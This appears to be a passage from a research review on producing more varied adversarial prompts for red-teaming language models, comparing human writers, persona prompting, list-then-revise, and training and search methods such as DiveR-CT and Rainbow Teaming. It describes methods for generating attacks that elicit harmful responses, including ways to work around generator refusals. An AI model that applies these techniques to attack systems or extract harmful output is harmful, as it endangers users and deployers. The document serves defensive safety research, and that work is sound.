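Examples were associated with higher success in the simulation, but they may also have reduced variety, as fixation research predicts. Feffer and colleagues didn't measure diversity, so their results don't show whether the additional successes exposed new failures or repeated earlier ones.

At the reported rates, 1,000 attacks would produce 217 successes with examples and 144 without. If 40% of the successes with examples and 60% of those without were distinct, each approach would produce about 87 distinct successes. Examples would therefore produce more distinct successes unless they reduced the distinct share by more than about a third.

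The researchers offer their attacks to other researchers on request, so somebody could start by measuring the diversity of the 100 attacks from each instruction set. This would only describe how models respond to five documents. To find out about people, a researcher could run an experiment along these lines:

- **Writers:** 150 paid adults write alone for 45 minutes, with the same list of harm topics and the same target model.
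- **Instructions:** The researcher randomly divides them into six groups of 25. They see no examples, three examples from one cell, or three examples that share neither topic nor tactic. Half of the writers in each of these conditions also get definitions of the harms.
- **Controls:** Each writer's examples come at random from a large bank, so that the result doesn't depend on one memorable prompt. Neutral text keeps all the briefs the same length.
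- **Scoring:** Coders who don't know the conditions merge duplicates and label topic and tactic, and separate judges label success.
- **Outcomes:** The researcher compares attack success rate, cells reached in equal random samples of prompts, and cells reached by successful prompts in those same samples.

The researcher should also measure copying directly, as the share of prompts that use the topic or tactic of an example the writer saw. Some prompts will match an example by chance, so the researcher should also assign a set from the bank to each writer who works without examples, never show it to them, and compare the match rates of the two groups.

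In the toy experiment, average copying rose by 13 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 23 points. Detecting a difference of that size 80% of the time takes about 50 people per condition, which this design provides for each type of example. The effect on the number of cells could easily be smaller, in which case 150 writers would be too few.

### Remedies for human writers

The simplest remedy is to leave out examples, but people without them still draw on ideas they already have. George and Wiley (2020), in *Need Something Different?*, note that people tend to rely on familiar, easily remembered ideas when they list uses for objects. Leaving out examples may also lower the success rate, if the difference in Feffer and colleagues' simulation applies to people. Some writers will also misunderstand the task, although showing them the submission format with a harmless question could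 prevent that.

Another option is to choose examples that differ widely from each other. All three examples in the 1993 experiment shared the features that the researchers counted, so it can't show what effect a varied set would have had. Mohanani and colleagues cite evidence that common examples cause more fixation than unusual ones. In the experiment by Ashkinaze and colleagues described earlier, seeing many AI-written ideas made people's ideas more diverse. Baigelenov and colleagues cite interviews in which some professional designers said they deliberately look at sources unrelated to their problem. However, somebody has to find and label good examples, and writers may still stay close to whichever one they like best.

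Teaching people about fixation might work better than telling them to be different. Howard, Maier and colleagues (2013), in *Overcoming design fixation through education and creativity methods*, gave three of Jansson and Smith's problems to 12 teams of master's students. Teams that learned about fixation beforehand copied fewer elements than the control teams (p = 0.025). A short lesson is easy to give, but 12 teams is a small sample.

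In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) gave instructions covering topics and tactics for adversarial prompts to 225 people, who then held 8,360 conversations with a proprietary model. A program assembled each participant's instructions from up to five parts: a rule to make the model break, how aggressively to attack, a type of use to imitate, a topic the participant chose before starting, and sometimes a demographic group to target. The researchers paid participants for their time, so nobody earned more by rushing.

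STAR compared about 4,000 of its conversations with similar numbers from Anthropic's 2022 dataset and a DEF CON event, whose instructions were more open. It sorted the conversations into 20 clusters by their embeddings. Clusters about racism, demographic hate, and gender and race bias held 51% of the STAR conversations, 15% of Anthropic's and 7% of DEF CON's. STAR's assignments steered people towards the intended harms.

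Weidinger and colleagues conclude that STAR did this without making the conversations more clustered, but their counts suggest that STAR's conversations were slightly more concentrated. The effective number of clusters, calculated from Shannon entropy, is 9.8 for STAR, 10.7 for Anthropic and 12.7 for DEF CON. Part of DEF CON's lead comes from clusters such as mathematics and refusals, which a red team may not care about. The projects also used different people, and the researchers acknowledge that this was not a controlled comparison. Assigned cells seem to be a good way to put variety where a team wants it, but there is no evidence that they increase variety overall.

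Random assignment also shows which combinations cause failures. In STAR, the model's tendency to produce hate speech or stereotypes about a combination of race and gender was not simply the sum of its tendencies for each. But people can follow only so many instructions at once, every added feature requires more conversations to test its combinations, and assignments may make it harder for experts to use their skills. Weidinger and colleagues suggest giving experts the assignments as inspiration rather than rules. Writers with assigned cells are also less likely to find harms that nobody listed, such as the animal abuse in Anthropic's data, so a team could leave part of each session unassigned.

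The evidence for breaks is mixed. The 23-minute delay in the 1993 experiment didn't help much, but it came before people had started inventing, so it didn't test a pause halfway through. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues cite earlier work in which time away from a problem reduced fixation. Breaks use paid time, and writers who talk to each other during them may return with the same ideas.

A restart goes further, since the writer puts away all earlier prompts and begins again with a new topic or imagined user. Smith argues in *The Constraining Effects of Initial Ideas* that first ideas can severely limit later ones, and that returning to a failed problem in a new context can help. Smith and colleagues also describe the classic water-jar experiments, in which people solved several problems with one method and then typically tried it on a problem it didn't suit. A red-teamer whose template has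 just worked may similarly reuse it where it doesn't fit.

No study described here has tested repeated restarts with red-teamers. Restarting too often could be counterproductive, because people's later ideas tend to be more creative than their first few, and an attack that builds up over several turns needs continuity. One compromise is to restart only after three consecutive prompts fall in the same cell, though the number three is arbitrary. Restarting is much easier with a language model, since a new session contains none of its earlier prompts.

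## Prompting a language model for more varied prompts

A language model often produces the same ideas again in a new session. Most of the evidence on how to prevent this comes from the study of fitness products by Deng, Brucks and Toubia. A few other studies have applied similar methods to adversarial prompts.

### Why asking again doesn't help much

Mode collapse is a model's tendency to return a few typical answers however often someone asks. One likely cause is training on human preferences, in which people choose between pairs of answers and developers train the model towards the chosen ones. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that people favour conventional answers even when the alternatives are equally correct. Collecting more preferences doesn't remove this bias, because the new data has it too. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*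 (2026), a survey, also links such training to less varied output.

Collapse isn't inevitable, though. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that after training on example answers, some models gave answers that were less varied than the examples, while others gave more varied ones. A red team should therefore measure how varied its own generator's prompts are.

In the fitness study, ideas from 83 separate GPT-4o sessions covered 85 combinations of categories. Another 16 sessions produced 160 more ideas but added only four new combinations. The last 16 human participants added 12, although people had already covered far more combinations.

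Raising a model's temperature setting makes unlikely words more likely, but increases variety only slightly. At temperature T, the model raises each word's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If two words have probabilities of 90% and 10% at a temperature of 1, they have about 81% and 19% at 1.5. Because this happens at every word, a high temperature disrupts grammar as well as ideas. When Deng, Brucks and Toubia raised GPT-4o's temperature from 1 to 1.5, the number of combinations in 990 ideas rose from 89 to 97, compared with 209 for people. At 2, the output was often too garbled to categorise.

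### Where sessions start

Deng, Brucks and Toubia argue that models repeat themselves for two reasons. The first is a lack of knowledge partitioning. Different people know different things, so they start from different ideas. Asked for a fitness product, a birdwatcher might suggest a hiking app that follows migration routes, while a software engineer who dislikes exercise might suggest a game. A model learns from the writing of millions of people, but training blends their knowledge, and every session draws on the same blend.

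The second reason is fixation. A model generates each word based on the text so far, so an early idea for a sensor that tracks progress makes later ideas more likely to be tracking devices too.

Their first experiment tested whether personas could give sessions different starting points. They recruited 121 people online and kept the 99 who had spent at most a tenth of the session on other screens. Each person submitted ten ideas, one at a time. GPT-4o did the same in 99 sessions per condition, with its earlier ideas still visible.

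In one condition, the model had no persona. In another, it took the role of a different fitness entrepreneur in each session, such as a founder of Fitbit. In the third, it was given an "ordinary" persona for each session, drawn at random from a public collection of over 200,000 invented people. These included a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding and an award-winning ink chemist.

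The researchers measured the two causes separately. For partitioning, they counted the categories covered by the first idea from each of ten random participants or sessions. The lowest possible score is 3, because every idea has one category on each of three dimensions, and the highest is 28. For fixation, they fitted a line to the total number of categories each participant or session had covered after each idea. The slope is roughly the number of new categories per idea, so a lower slope means more fixation.

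| | Combinations from all 99 | Categories in ten first ideas | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 208 | 14.3 | 1.020 |
| Model, no persona | 89 | 8.7 | 1.023 |
| Model, creative personas | 164 | 12.3 | 0.985 |
| Model, ordinary personas | 208 | 14.1 | 0.875 |

Without a persona, the model explored as quickly within a session as people did, but it reached fewer combinations because its sessions started from similar points. With ordinary personas, it reached almost as many combinations as people did. However, these personas increased fixation, probably because a persona stays in the model's context and influences every later idea.

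Creative personas did less to separate the starting points. The researchers suggest this is because texts often mention famous founders together, so the model associates them with similar ideas. If so, well-known hackers would be a poor choice of personas for a red team that wants variety.

Most of the reported p-values are tiny, but they come from comparing 100 overlapping random groups, and drawing more groups would make the p-values even smaller. The sizes of the differences are more informative.

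### Listing ideas before writing them out

The second experiment tested a remedy for fixation. The model listed ten short titles, revised them to be bolder and more different from one another, and then expanded each into a sentence. The researchers call this chain-of-thought prompting, but "list-then-revise" describes it better. In a human version of the task, participants wrote ten short summaries on one page, then revised and extended them to make them more distinct. After exclusions, 83 people remained, so each condition in the comparison has 83 participants or sessions.

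| | Combinations, one idea at a time | Combinations, list-then-revise | Slope, one at a time | Slope, list-then-revise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 196 | 184 | 1.020 | 1.035 |
| Model, no persona | 85 | 152 | 1.023 | 1.354 |
| Model, ordinary personas | 190 | 240 | 0.875 | 1.067 |

Combining ordinary personas with list-then-revise produced 240 combinations, 22% more than people did. List-then-revise alone had the steepest slope but produced only 152 combinations, because its sessions still began with similar ideas. Ten first ideas covered an average of 9.3 categories, compared with 8.7 without list-then-revise.

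People gained nothing from the procedure. This fits the toy and creature experiments, in which people told to avoid the examples copied them just as much. In their review *Innovating with Generative AI*, De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues (2026) suggest that trying to avoid an idea keeps it in a person's mind, whereas developers train models to follow instructions such as "make these different". Toubia is an author of both papers, so the review isn't independent support.

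Part of the model's improvement may come from writing all ten ideas in one reply, as it did in the list-then-revise conditions, rather than from revising them. In the other conditions, it wrote the ideas one at a time. The researchers therefore also had it revise full ideas it had already written one at a time. Combinations rose only from 85 to 103 without personas and from 190 to 203 with them, about a quarter of the gains in the list-then-revise conditions. With personas, the slope didn't improve significantly (p = 0.18).

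So most of the benefit comes from listing short titles first, from writing the ideas together, or from both. Deng, Brucks and Toubia favour the first explanation, because a short title gives the model less text to imitate when it writes later ideas. Testing it would take another condition in which the model writes ten full ideas in one reply without revising them.

The study covered only fitness products, and it measured variety without checking whether the ideas were good. It therefore doesn't show whether the same prompting would produce adversarial prompts that work.

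### Newer models can start even closer together

The researchers repeated both experiments with two newer models. With no persona, ten first ideas from GPT-5.6 Sol covered only 4.2 categories on average, close to the minimum of 3 and less than half of GPT-4o's 8.7. Its slope was 0.992, so it then explored about as quickly as GPT-4o. Gemini 3.1 Pro started about as broadly as GPT-4o, with 9.1 categories, but its slope was lower, at 0.895. A single diversity score would not have shown that one model started more narrowly and the other explored more slowly.

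Both remedies still worked. With 99 sessions each, ordinary personas and list-then-revise together reached 264 combinations with GPT-4o, 263 with GPT-5.6 Sol and 274 with Gemini.

The advantage of ordinary personas over creative ones seems to be shrinking. It fell from 44 combinations with GPT-4o to 26 with GPT-5.6 Sol, though the drop could be due to chance (p = 0.07). For a red team using a recent model, giving every session a different persona probably matters more than choosing ordinary ones.

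### Personas for adversarial prompts

The two PersonaTeaming papers tested personas directly on adversarial prompts. Both added a persona to the instructions of RainbowPlus, a program that repeatedly rewrites harmful requests using combinations of risk categories and attack styles. The fixed personas included two experts (a political strategist and a historical revisionist) and two ordinary users (a stay-at-home mother and a yoga instructor).

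In other conditions, a model invented a new persona for each request, rated how well the new and current personas suited that request, and kept the one with the higher rating.

In the 2025 paper, Deng, Kim and colleagues used GPT-4o to write the prompts, answer them and judge the answers. In 2026, Deng, Jha and colleagues again used GPT-4o to write the prompts and judge the answers, but averaged the results over six target models. Diversity is 1 minus Self-BLEU.

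| | Success, 2025 | Diversity, 2025 | Success, 2026 | Diversity, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 0.11 | 0.61 | 0.153 | 0.592 |
| Political strategist | 0.18 | 0.49 | about 0.21 | 0.553 |
| Historical revisionist | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.257 | 0.580 |
| Stay-at-home mother | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.143 | 0.565 |
| Yoga instructor | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.133 | 0.633 |
| Invented experts | 0.23 | 0.62 | 0.223 | 0.632 |
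| Invented users | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.160 | 0.670 |

Using one expert persona for every prompt raised success but lowered diversity, while inventing many personas raised success and kept diversity at or above the baseline. We would expect this from the fitness study, since a shared persona gives every prompt the same starting point.

The historical revisionist's high success rate is less impressive than it looks, because many of the extra successes may exploit one already known weakness. That persona tends to set requests in an earlier era, and the words most typical of the baseline's successful prompts suggest that the baseline already used this tactic. The diversity score doesn't show whether this is so, because it measures the wording of all the prompts rather than the tactics of the successful ones.

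Deng, Jha and colleagues suggest that everyday details, such as a persona's job and family, mainly increase diversity, while explicit motives mainly increase success. This is plausible, but expert and user personas differed in other ways too. An experiment could test it by adding or removing only a persona's motive.

The programs also rewrote existing requests, while the model in the fitness study had to generate ideas for new products. A persona can change how a request sounds without changing the harm requested. Diao and colleagues reported high diversity for their persona-based program, but this isn't clear evidence for personas either, because the program differed from the template-based ones in many other ways.

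Personas can also be stereotypes. In a study with 11 industry practitioners, one said that most of the rewritten prompts sounded like outsiders describing a group. Deng, Jha and colleagues recommend describing a persona's circumstances, such as working nights or caring for a parent, instead of a group's supposed traits. They also advise reporting the personas that failed to elicit harmful responses, so that readers don't take the results as a ranking of dangerous identities.

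The same practitioners wrote their own personas and then edited the resulting prompts. Those who made more edits had more successful attacks (a correlation of .79), and those who wrote more personas had fewer (−.68). With only 11 people, these correlations only weakly suggest that time spent improving a prompt leads to more successful attacks than time spent inventing another persona. They also don't measure variety, which more personas might still have increased.

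### Asking for probabilities

In verbalized sampling, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2025, the user asks a model for several answers and the probability of each. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking for five jokes about coffee, where the model might give the first a probability of 0.35 and the second 0.25. The user then picks one at random according to those probabilities. A red team that wants unusual ideas could keep the whole list, since picking by probability would still favour the typical ones.

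Verbalized sampling looks useful compared with asking for one answer at a time. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) describes a search for harmless-looking instructions that make computer-using agents behave unsafely. Verbalized sampling over several turns produced more varied instructions than separate single requests, especially with the most capable generators. This task is close to adversarial prompting, although the instructions were benign.

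Asking for a long list may work as well as verbalized sampling. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the two methods on simple questions, using up to 100 answers. GPT-4o reached a coverage of 92.8% with a plain list and 77.6% with the original verbalized-sampling prompt. Llama 8B, a much smaller model, reached 92.4% and 89.3%. A reworded version of verbalized sampling narrowed the gap for GPT-4o (87.2%) and slightly beat the plain list for Llama (93.8%). Much of the method's benefit may therefore come from writing many answers together, which could also explain part of the list-then-revise result.

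### Asking for unusual ideas

*IDEAFix* (Carichon, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 prompting strategies on five models. The models worked on 81 briefs, each with several variations, for products, services, strategies and procedures. Two strategies were plain requests for ideas. Most of the others adapted methods designed for people, such as brainstorming and TRIZ, a problem-solving method for inventors. Four were written for models, such as a request to go outside conventional categories.

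They measured an idea's novelty as its distance from the closest idea that the plain requests had produced, and a list's diversity as the nearest-neighbour distance within it.

| | Ideas per list | Diversity | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| First plain request | 24.2 | 0.433 | 0.468 |
| Third brainstorming version | 30.3 | 0.438 | 0.498 |
| Second TRIZ version | 9.3 | 0.465 | 0.542 |
| Third version written for models | 23.6 | 0.460 | 0.525 |

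The TRIZ version had the highest novelty, but its lists were less than half as long as those from the plain request, so their diversity scores aren't comparable. The version written for models is a fairer comparison because its lists were almost as long as the plain ones, and it scored higher than the plain request on both novelty and diversity. Carichon and colleagues conclude that short, explicit requests for unconventional ideas tend to work better than elaborate creativity methods. The improvements are modest and were measured only with embeddings.

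Adding a surprising adjective to the brief moved ideas further from the usual ones but made the ideas within each list more alike, much as a persona did. Switching models didn't solve the problem either, since all five repeatedly produced ideas about digital technology. A red team that uses several models should check how much the models' ideas overlap before treating them as independent.

### A procedure for adversarial prompts

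Prompting is worth trying before training a special generator. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), successful attacks from an ordinary model were slightly more varied than those from the best trained models. The procedure below combines the best-supported methods, though nobody appears to have tested the whole sequence on adversarial prompts.

1. **Vary the starting point.** Open a new session for each persona, and draw the personas at random from a large, mixed collection.
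2. **List short ideas.** Ask for ten ideas of a few words each, giving only the harm topic, the tactic and the assumed user.
3. **Revise for difference.** Have the model compare the ten ideas and replace any that resemble one another.
4. **Expand.** Turn each idea into a full prompt only after the list is final.
5. **Check both causes.** Label the ideas, then measure first ideas and slopes separately.

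If the labels cover ten topics, eight tactics and five kinds of user, the first ideas from ten sessions can reach between 3 and 23 categories. If they reach only five, the sessions are starting with nearly the same kind of idea. The team then needs more varied personas, because revising each list more thoroughly would do little to vary the first ideas.

Suppose the first five ideas in a session bring the running total of categories to 3, 5, 6, 8 and 8. The fitted line has a slope of 1.3 categories per idea. A session with totals of 3, 4, 4, 5 and 5 has a slope of 0.5, so it needs a better revision step or a restart. Like flexibility scores, slopes are comparable only between lists of the same length.

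The team should also keep the list from before the revision, because revising can change which idea comes first. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, list-then-revise without personas lowered the first-idea score from 9.1 to 7.1. If the team assigns a topic to each session, it should leave topics out of the first-idea score, since otherwise the score will only measure the team's own assignments.

Personas can't replace people entirely. De Freitas and colleagues point out that these methods produce only ideas accessible from a model's existing knowledge, and that some ideas require experience of an unsolved problem. A model playing a night-shift nurse may miss requests that a real nurse would think of.

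### When the generator refuses

A model asked to write adversarial prompts may refuse, which rarely happens when it is asked for fitness product ideas. In preliminary tests for *ADVERSA* (2026), GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write attacks. In *ATTCK-R* (2026), most of the instruction-tuned models tried as attackers refused. Some produced correctly formatted output that contained no real attack, which software can easily count as a valid prompt.

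Refusals distort a set if they are more common for some harms than for others. Suppose a team requests 100 prompts about insults and 100 about weapons, and the generator refuses 10 of the first and 85 of the second. The set then has 90 prompts about insults and 15 about weapons, so weapons make up 14% of it instead of half. If the team kept asking until it had 100 of each, the set would still be biased, because the generator would probably write only the mildest weapons prompts.

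Refusals can also leave gaps within a topic. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models may refuse a request about one demographic group and comply with the same request about another. A prompt set written by such a model could contain many attacks on some groups and few on others, and a reader might conclude that the target model treats the underrepresented groups well.

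Refusals can also bias a comparison of prompting methods. If a persona makes the generator refuse less often, the set may become more varied even though the persona hasn't led to new ideas. Carichon and colleagues deliberately included sensitive briefs, such as ones about fraud, but removed refusals before scoring, so their averages describe only the ideas that the models wrote.

Choosing a generator that refuses less creates a different bias. *ATTCK-R* had to limit its attackers to one family of models, Qwen-3, whose tendencies influenced every prompt.

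Some practitioners who used PersonaTeaming were also more reluctant to escalate harmful content when they wrote a persona as "I" than when they described someone else.

A team should record the topic, tactic, persona and outcome of every request, counting refusals and empty attacks as outcomes. It should report the refusal rate for each cell along with the diversity scores. Where the generator often refuses, a person or a different model can write the missing prompts. Labeling each prompt with its writer will show whether the generator couldn't produce the ideas or only refused to write them down.

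## Training and search methods that reward diversity

A red team can also train a generator to write attacks, or run a search program that repeatedly improves on earlier attacks. Either method can raise the attack success rate far above what prompting achieves, but the attacks tend to become less varied unless the objective rewards variety. The results below come from adversarial prompts, so they need less extrapolation than the psychological evidence. These papers mostly don't use creativity scores, so the links to those scores are an interpretation.

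### Why success alone favours a few approaches

Reinforcement learning makes a generator more likely to write the kinds of prompts that have earned a high reward. The basic objective for red teaming, which dates from 2022, is:

expected success − β × KL

KL measures how far the generator has moved from the model it started as, and β sets how much that movement costs.

Suppose a generator starts out using two approaches equally often, and they succeed 40% and 30% of the time. If β is 0, the best policy is to always use the first approach, although the second succeeds nearly as often. If β is positive, the best policy uses the first approach e^(0.1/β) times as often as the second. That is about 2.7 times as often when β is 0.1 and about 22,000 times as often when β is 0.01. A high β preserves variety, but *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) points out that it also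 keeps the generator close to a starting model that may be bad at red teaming.

Many recent programs use group-relative policy optimization (GRPO). The generator writes several attacks on the same request, and the program scores each one against the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If 4 of 16 attacks succeed, each success gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. A success that uses a new approach gets the same advantage as one that repeats an old approach. If all 16 succeed in the same way, every advantage is 0, which gives the generator no incentive to try anything else.

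### How much variety training removes

*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, June 2026) reported that attackers trained with GRPO converged on a narrow set of framings. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, November 2026) measured the loss of diversity in three training runs.

Tava trained an attacker with 14 billion parameters against a smaller target model, which trained in alternation to refuse the attacks that had worked. The attacker's only reward was success. After each update, it wrote eight attacks on each of 26 harmful requests, and Tava calculated attack diversity retention (ADR):

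ADR = Σ d(b, trained attacker) / Σ d(b, untrained attacker)

Here d is the mean embedding distance between the valid attacks on request b, and both sums run over the same requests. An ADR of 1 means the attacker has kept all its initial spread, and 0.75 means it has lost a quarter of it.

| At the end of training | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| ADR, matched for length | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
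| First attack succeeds, before and after training | 4%, 85% | 0%, 58% | 0%, 77% |
| Attack length compared with the start | 1.89 times | 1.16 times | 2.07 times |
| Largest strategy family's share of successes | 79% | 63% | 32% |

The attacker kept only 61% to 63% of its spread while its success rate rose steeply. These rates are for attacks on the original target, so they don't depend on how well the target had learned to refuse.

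Part of the drop in ADR comes from attacks growing longer during training, since longer attacks had more similar embeddings even before training. Tava therefore sorted pairs of attacks into three bands by average length and compared distances within each band. This raised ADR to between 0.68 and 0.72, so length accounts for roughly a fifth to a quarter of the loss. The correction is incomplete, because the top band has no upper limit and held at least 92% of the later pairs in two of the runs. However, the attacks in Run 2 grew by only 16% and lost just as much spread, which suggests that length isn't the main cause.

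ADR also shows little about strategies. An automatic labeller sorted the successful attacks into seven families. By the end, one family made up 79% of the successes in Run 1, while four families made up between 17% and 32% each in Run 3, yet the two runs had the same ADR. ADR is a ratio of mean pairwise distances, a measure that Su and colleagues advise against. It also covers only attacks on the same request, so it can't show whether an attacker that chose its own topics would narrow those too.

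The evidence is limited to three runs, all on the same 26 requests. Tava ended training after 12 rounds, partly for budget reasons and after checkpoints had shown a clear loss in every run. The planned tests on other requests were never run. Stopping after a loss had appeared makes the result look firmer than it is, because ADR fluctuated. In Run 1 it fell to 0.66 after 16 updates and was back at 0.83 two updates later. Early measurements would have been even more misleading, because ADR first rose to 1.41 in Run 1 and 1.66 in Run 2.

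A follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), looked for the cause of the narrowing by comparing the usual training with two variants, one in which the target never changed and one that halved the attacker's learning rate. After 12 updates, ADR was 0.891 with a changing target and 0.496 with a fixed one. A changing target therefore doesn't seem to cause the narrowing and may delay it, perhaps because the attacker has to switch approaches when one stops working. Attacks that resembled earlier successes also succeeded 10 to 15 percentage points more often than those that resembled earlier failures, which gives the attacker an incentive to keep producing attacks like the ones that worked.

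Tava concludes that the narrowing appears to start with the success-only reward. This is plausible, but all three versions used that reward, so the experiment didn't test it directly. Each version also ran only once. In the earlier study, three runs of the same procedure ranged from 0.79 to 1.08 after eight updates, so chance could explain much of the gap between 0.496 and 0.891.

### Two fixes that acted on words

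Bullwinkel and colleagues tried to prevent the collapse by controlling token entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next words. Their first method added a bonus when entropy fell below a set level, but only for the first five tokens of an attack, which set its strategy. Their second method estimated how each token's update would change entropy, then rescaled the updates so that the increases and decreases cancelled out.

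They trained three attackers for 200 steps each and had them write eight attacks per request.

| | No fix | Entropy bonus | Entropy balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final token entropy | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Attack success rate | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| 1 − Self-BLEU | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Mean embedding distance | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The bonus slightly increased both diversity measures but lowered the success rate by about ten points, and a stronger bonus made the attacks incoherent. Balancing changed very little. When the researchers read the attacks, they found that the bonus had mostly varied the surface framing and that neither fix had restored a real range of strategies. They recommend rewarding new strategies instead.

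The judgement about strategies comes from reading samples rather than counting labelled attacks. The comparison also lacks an untrained attacker, so it shows that the fixes did little but cannot show how much variety the attackers had lost during training.

### Bonuses for novelty

*Curiosity-driven Red-teaming* was an early attempt to reward variety directly. It adds two kinds of term to the basic objective:

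success − β × KL − λ₀ log p(prompt) + λ₁ × novelty₁ + λ₂ × novelty₂

The log term is another entropy bonus, since it is larger for prompts to which the generator assigned low probability. The novelty terms compare a prompt's words and embedding with those of the generator's earlier prompts. A prompt's reward falls each time the generator repeats it, which pushes the generator towards new prompts.

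This bonus rewards originality compared with the generator's own past outputs, so a trick that thousands of people have published still earns the full bonus the first time the generator uses it.

The embedding bonus also discourages repetition less as the pool of past prompts grows, because it compares each prompt with the average of everything before it, and one new prompt hardly changes the average of a large pool (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025, *DiveR-CT*). Suppose the generator has written 1,000 prompts and then writes an unusual one with a similarity of 0.1 to all of them. If it writes the same prompt again, the average similarity rises only from 0.1 to about 0.101, so the copy earns almost the same bonus as the original. Zhao and colleagues observed generators repeating outliers like this.

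They solve this by comparing each prompt with only its 16 nearest neighbours. Once the history contains 16 copies of a prompt, another copy has only identical neighbours and gets the lowest possible novelty score. In their tests, comparing with the whole history gave a higher mean distance than using 16 neighbours (0.411 against 0.391) but a lower Vendi score for both words and meaning. The generator had improved on the rewarded measure without becoming more varied on the others.

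### Alternatives to maximising success

DiveR-CT also changes how success enters the objective. A classifier might give one harmful response a score of 0.96 and another 0.83, but a red team has little reason to prefer the first. Maximising the score makes the generator chase this difference at the expense of variety. Zhao and colleagues therefore set a threshold:

maximise novelty, provided that the average harmfulness score is at least the threshold

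The weight on harmfulness rises when average harmfulness falls below a threshold and drops when it is above. A second constraint limits gibberish. Success is therefore a minimum requirement, like usefulness in the definition of creativity, but it applies to the average, so individual prompts can still fail.

To compare methods fairly, the researchers tuned them to similar success rates. Higher numbers in both diversity columns mean more variety.

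| Success rate | Method | Word diversity | Vendi score for meaning, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.89 | Success only | 0.037 | 0.010 |
| 0.87 | Curiosity | 0.570 | 0.076 |
| 0.87 | DiveR-CT | 0.746 | 0.110 |
| 0.69 | Curiosity | 0.802 | 0.084 |
| 0.69 | DiveR-CT | 0.834 | 0.123 |
| 0.44 | Curiosity | 0.829 | 0.083 |
| 0.49 | DiveR-CT | 0.843 | 0.128 |

DiveR-CT did better at every success level. But simply reducing the weight on success raised the curiosity method's word diversity from 0.570 to 0.802, a larger gain than switching to DiveR-CT gave at the same success rate. When a paper reports more diversity but less success, its method may therefore have only traded one for the other.

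The nearest-neighbour bonus explains some of DiveR-CT's lead. At the lowest success level, adding it to the curiosity method raised the Vendi score from 0.083 to 0.102, while DiveR-CT scored 0.128. The main target was a version of GPT-2, which is very weak by current standards, but DiveR-CT also produced more varied attacks against Llama 2 and Llama 3 chat models.

Another alternative is to generate prompts in proportion to their reward. *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (2024) does this with generative flow networks, or GFlowNets. If the rewards for two equally common approaches are 0.4 and 0.3, the generator should use them 57% and 43% of the time, whereas one that only maximised reward would drop the second. Temperature settings control how peaked the reward is, and the paper found the results overly sensitive to them. Raising both rewards to the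 tenth power, for example, would change the split to 95% and 5%. The paper therefore adds a second stage, which trains the generator to imitate the high-reward prompts collected in the first.

Zhao and colleagues object that GFlowNets give the generator no incentive to look for kinds of attack missing from its starting data. *Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026) adds that these networks are themselves prone to mode collapse, especially when the reward is noisy. Training is unstable partly because it requires estimating the total reward of all possible prompts. Stable-GFlowNet compares prompts in pairs, so the total cancels out. It also ignores some unreliable comparisons and discourages gibberish.

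### An archive with one best prompt per cell

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, took a different approach that doesn't train the generator at all. Their program keeps a grid of ten risk categories by ten attack styles, with one prompt in each of the 100 cells. It then repeats five steps:

1. Pick a stored prompt at random and a different cell to aim for, favouring cells whose prompts are weak.
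2. Have a language model rewrite the prompt to fit the new cell's risk category and attack style.
3. Discard the rewrite if its wording is too close to the original.
4. Send the rewrite to the target, and have a judge model compare the response with the one that the cell's current prompt drew.
5. Keep whichever prompt drew the more harmful response.

After 2,000 rounds against Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, about 92% of the stored prompts succeeded. Each prompt is compared only with others in its cell, so a very successful fraud prompt can't replace a mediocre one about self-harm.

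An archive of this kind enforces flexibility by reserving a place for every category, but not originality within or across cells. Without the third step, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but 1 − Self-BLEU fell from 0.58 to 0.21 and the compression ratio doubled. The program had filled many cells with nearly the same prompt, which grid coverage alone would not have revealed.

The program also labels each rewrite with its intended cell, without checking that the text fits. As with Damianakis and Psounis's program, some prompts probably don't show the intended technique, so a blind labeller might find fewer than 100 occupied cells.

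The search was more successful when it reused prompts from other cells than when it wrote every prompt from scratch or rewrote prompts only within their own cells. In a separate test on trivia questions, starting from scratch also reduced variety, measured as 1 − Self-BLEU, from 0.50 to 0.40. Building on earlier ideas didn't help the product designers in Girotra and colleagues' experiment, but here the program assigns each rewrite a new category, which probably limits fixation.

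Later work has extended the archive in several directions. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, use the grid to train several attackers, each responsible for some of the attack styles. The program requests a cell, and the reward is a product:

reward = P(requested category) × P(requested style) × harmfulness

Judge models use the finished attack and the response to estimate harmfulness and the probabilities that the attack fits its assigned category and style. The reward is the product of these three scores. If harmfulness and the category probability are both 0.9 but the style probability is only 0.1, the reward is 0.081. An attacker that ignores its assigned category or style therefore gets little reward.

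| Cells reached | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 60% | 69% | 73% |
| Success-only reward | 58% | 60% | 66% |
| GFlowNets | 81% | 75% | 79% |
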